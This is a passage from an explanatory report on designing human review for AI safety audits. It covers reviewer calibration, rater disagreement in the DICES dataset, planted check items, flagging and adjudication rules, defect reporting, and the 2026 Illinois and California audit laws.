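Six of the seven students matched the experts more often in the second round, with gains of 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The seventh matched them slightly less often, and the researchers dropped that student from the panel. The remaining six matched the experts 78.8% of the time in that round.

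This is weak evidence that the workshop helped. The second set of messages may have been easier, and no group did both rounds without the workshop. The two students who gained most had started with two of the three lowest scores, and people who do unusually badly on one test tend to do better on the next by chance. The exercise was still useful because it identified a struggling reviewer before the main scoring began.

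| Human work in the counselling study | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert calibration and writing the manual | 40 | $2,500 |
| Training and reliability workshops | 15 | $1,500 |
| Main scoring | 163 | $6,528 |
| Total | 218 | $10,528 |

Preparation took a quarter of the hours and 38% of the money. An auditor who reuses the manual would spend most of that time and money only once.

The yes-or-no flags, which most resemble the veto questions in an audit, had the lowest percentage agreement with the experts, at 73.3%. Badawi and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of positive cases. That explanation doesn't fit well, because rare defects lower kappa but tend to raise percentage agreement. Positive cases also weren't rare overall. In the main scoring, reviewers raised between 53% and 66% of the flags on average, depending on the model, though single flags such as incoherence may have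 been uncommon. Perhaps questions like "Is the response directive?" are hard to answer with a yes or no.

### When people disagree about what is safe

Training reviewers to apply a definition doesn't show that the definition is right. Pharmacists can usually settle whether two drugs are safe together, but whether a joke about ethnicity is harmful depends more on who is judging.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports an unusually large number of safety judgements, collected to study such differences. In the smaller of its two datasets, 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic backgrounds each rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The form had 16 safety criteria covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. Raters could answer "unsure" or, in each set of questions, choose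 "other" for problems that nobody had listed, and both options are worth copying in an audit.

Most datasets have only three to five raters per conversation. If 30% of people consider a conversation unsafe, a majority of three raters will call it unsafe only 22% of the time, although at least one of the three will object 66% of the time. An auditor who sees only the majority verdict will usually miss the objection. With about 100 raters, the auditor can estimate the share of people who consider the conversation unsafe to within about 9 percentage points.

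At two minutes per rating, collecting 100 ratings for each of 1,000 outputs would take over 3,300 hours. An auditor could instead have a few people read every output and send only the disputed ones to a large panel. The panel's ratings can be used to estimate how many people object, but someone still has to decide how many objections are enough for a veto. If the outputs mainly threaten a small group, requiring a majority of the whole panel to object is probably the wrong test.

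Removing bad raters is harder when people sincerely disagree. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters, including people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Identical labels were a good sign of carelessness in their data, where half the conversations had been labelled unsafe, but a careful reviewer auditing a system that rarely fails may correctly pass every output. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

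### Independent verdicts, hidden checks and repeats

At least two people should read each output and record a verdict before seeing anyone else's, including an AI system's. Reviewers tend to defer to each other and to AI suggestions, and the estimate of missed defects depends on their judging independently. Double reading is expensive, and Badawi and colleagues mostly did without it in their main scoring. They had 4,924 judgements of 4,100 responses, so roughly 80% or more of the responses had only one reader.

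Hidden check items measure how many defects the reviewers catch. The auditor plants a dangerous fault in each of several safe outputs and mixes them in with the rest. The auditor also includes unedited outputs that experts have confirmed are safe, because otherwise a reviewer could score well by flagging everything. In *DeepFact*, specialists missed about a quarter to a half of the planted errors, so a catch rate of 70% is a realistic assumption for difficult material.

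A small number of planted faults gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If a reviewer finds 35 of 50, the estimate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 83%. If the reviewer then finds no faults in a sample of 300 outputs, the upper limit on the defect rate is about 1.4% at a 70% catch rate and 1.7% at 57%. The planted faults should also resemble the ones the system really produces. If the planted doses are absurdly high, reviewers will find them easily and appear better than they are.

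The same items can show whether reviewers' mistakes are independent. If they are, two reviewers who each miss 30% of the planted faults should both miss about 9% of them, or four or five out of 50. If they both miss 12, they tend to miss the same faults, and the estimate from their overlapping flags will be too low.

Showing reviewers some outputs a second time measures their consistency, but a random selection would reveal little. A reviewer who flags 2% of outputs would have flagged only about one in a random set of 50, and could look almost perfectly consistent by passing everything the second time. The auditor should therefore repeat a good share of the flagged and borderline outputs. Repeats can also help identify sincere disagreement. A reviewer who calls the same joke harmful twice, weeks apart, probably means it, while one who changes their answer may have been unsure or careless.

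### Checking the flags and reporting the misses

A majority vote can discard a correct warning in an audit, although it works well for reducing noise in a preference study. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are dangerous, and three reviewers, whose errors are independent, each catch 70% of the dangerous outputs and wrongly flag 2% of the safe ones.

| Rule for flagging an output | Dangerous outputs flagged, of 20 | Safe outputs flagged, of 980 |
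|---|---|---|
| One reviewer reads everything | 14 | 20 |
| At least two of three flag it | 16 | 1 |
| Any of three flags it | 19 or 20 | 58 |

The last rule catches almost every dangerous output but also flags many safe ones. An adjudicator, another expert who decides disputed cases, can then check about 77 flagged outputs instead of all 1,000. The adjudicator should see each reviewer's reasons and highlighted words, but not the reviewers' names or seniority.

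Adjudication can't correct mistakes that nobody noticed, such as those the specialist and the AI agent shared in *DeepFact*. The adjudicator should therefore also read some outputs that every reviewer passed, but a small sample is a weak check. In the two-reviewer example, about 10 defects remain among 970 passed outputs. An adjudicator who read 100 of those outputs without missing a defect would still have a 34% chance of finding none.

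The final report should count the confirmed defects and estimate the missed ones. In that example, the defect rate is 3% from confirmed defects alone and 4% with the estimated misses included. The report should also state how the auditor chose the outputs, how many people read each one, what share of planted faults they caught, and how often the system refused harmless questions. If the auditor removed any reviewers, the report should give the reasons and show the results with and without them, because removing people who disagree raises agreement even if they were right.

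### What the 2026 audit laws require

Two US states passed laws on AI audits in 2026, but neither specifies how many people should read an output or how accurate those readers must be. Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed one of them, SB 315, on July 6. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of large developers of the most advanced AI models. The annual audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer qualifies, whichever is later, and auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards.

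The Illinois General Assembly's text bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and developers can't make an auditor's payment depend on the audit's result. Auditors must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls, and describe their methods and the information they reviewed. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that fails to have an audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

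California's AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register from January 1, 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", report the limitations of each audit and keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. They must also explain the basis for any claims that their protocols are accurate, reliable or valid. An auditor who used human reviewers could cite the reviewers' catch rate on hidden check items, which would support such claims much better than 98% agreement.

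More specific rules may come later. Another bill, SB 813, would create a commission to write standards, procedures and criteria for auditors who assess AI systems, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.
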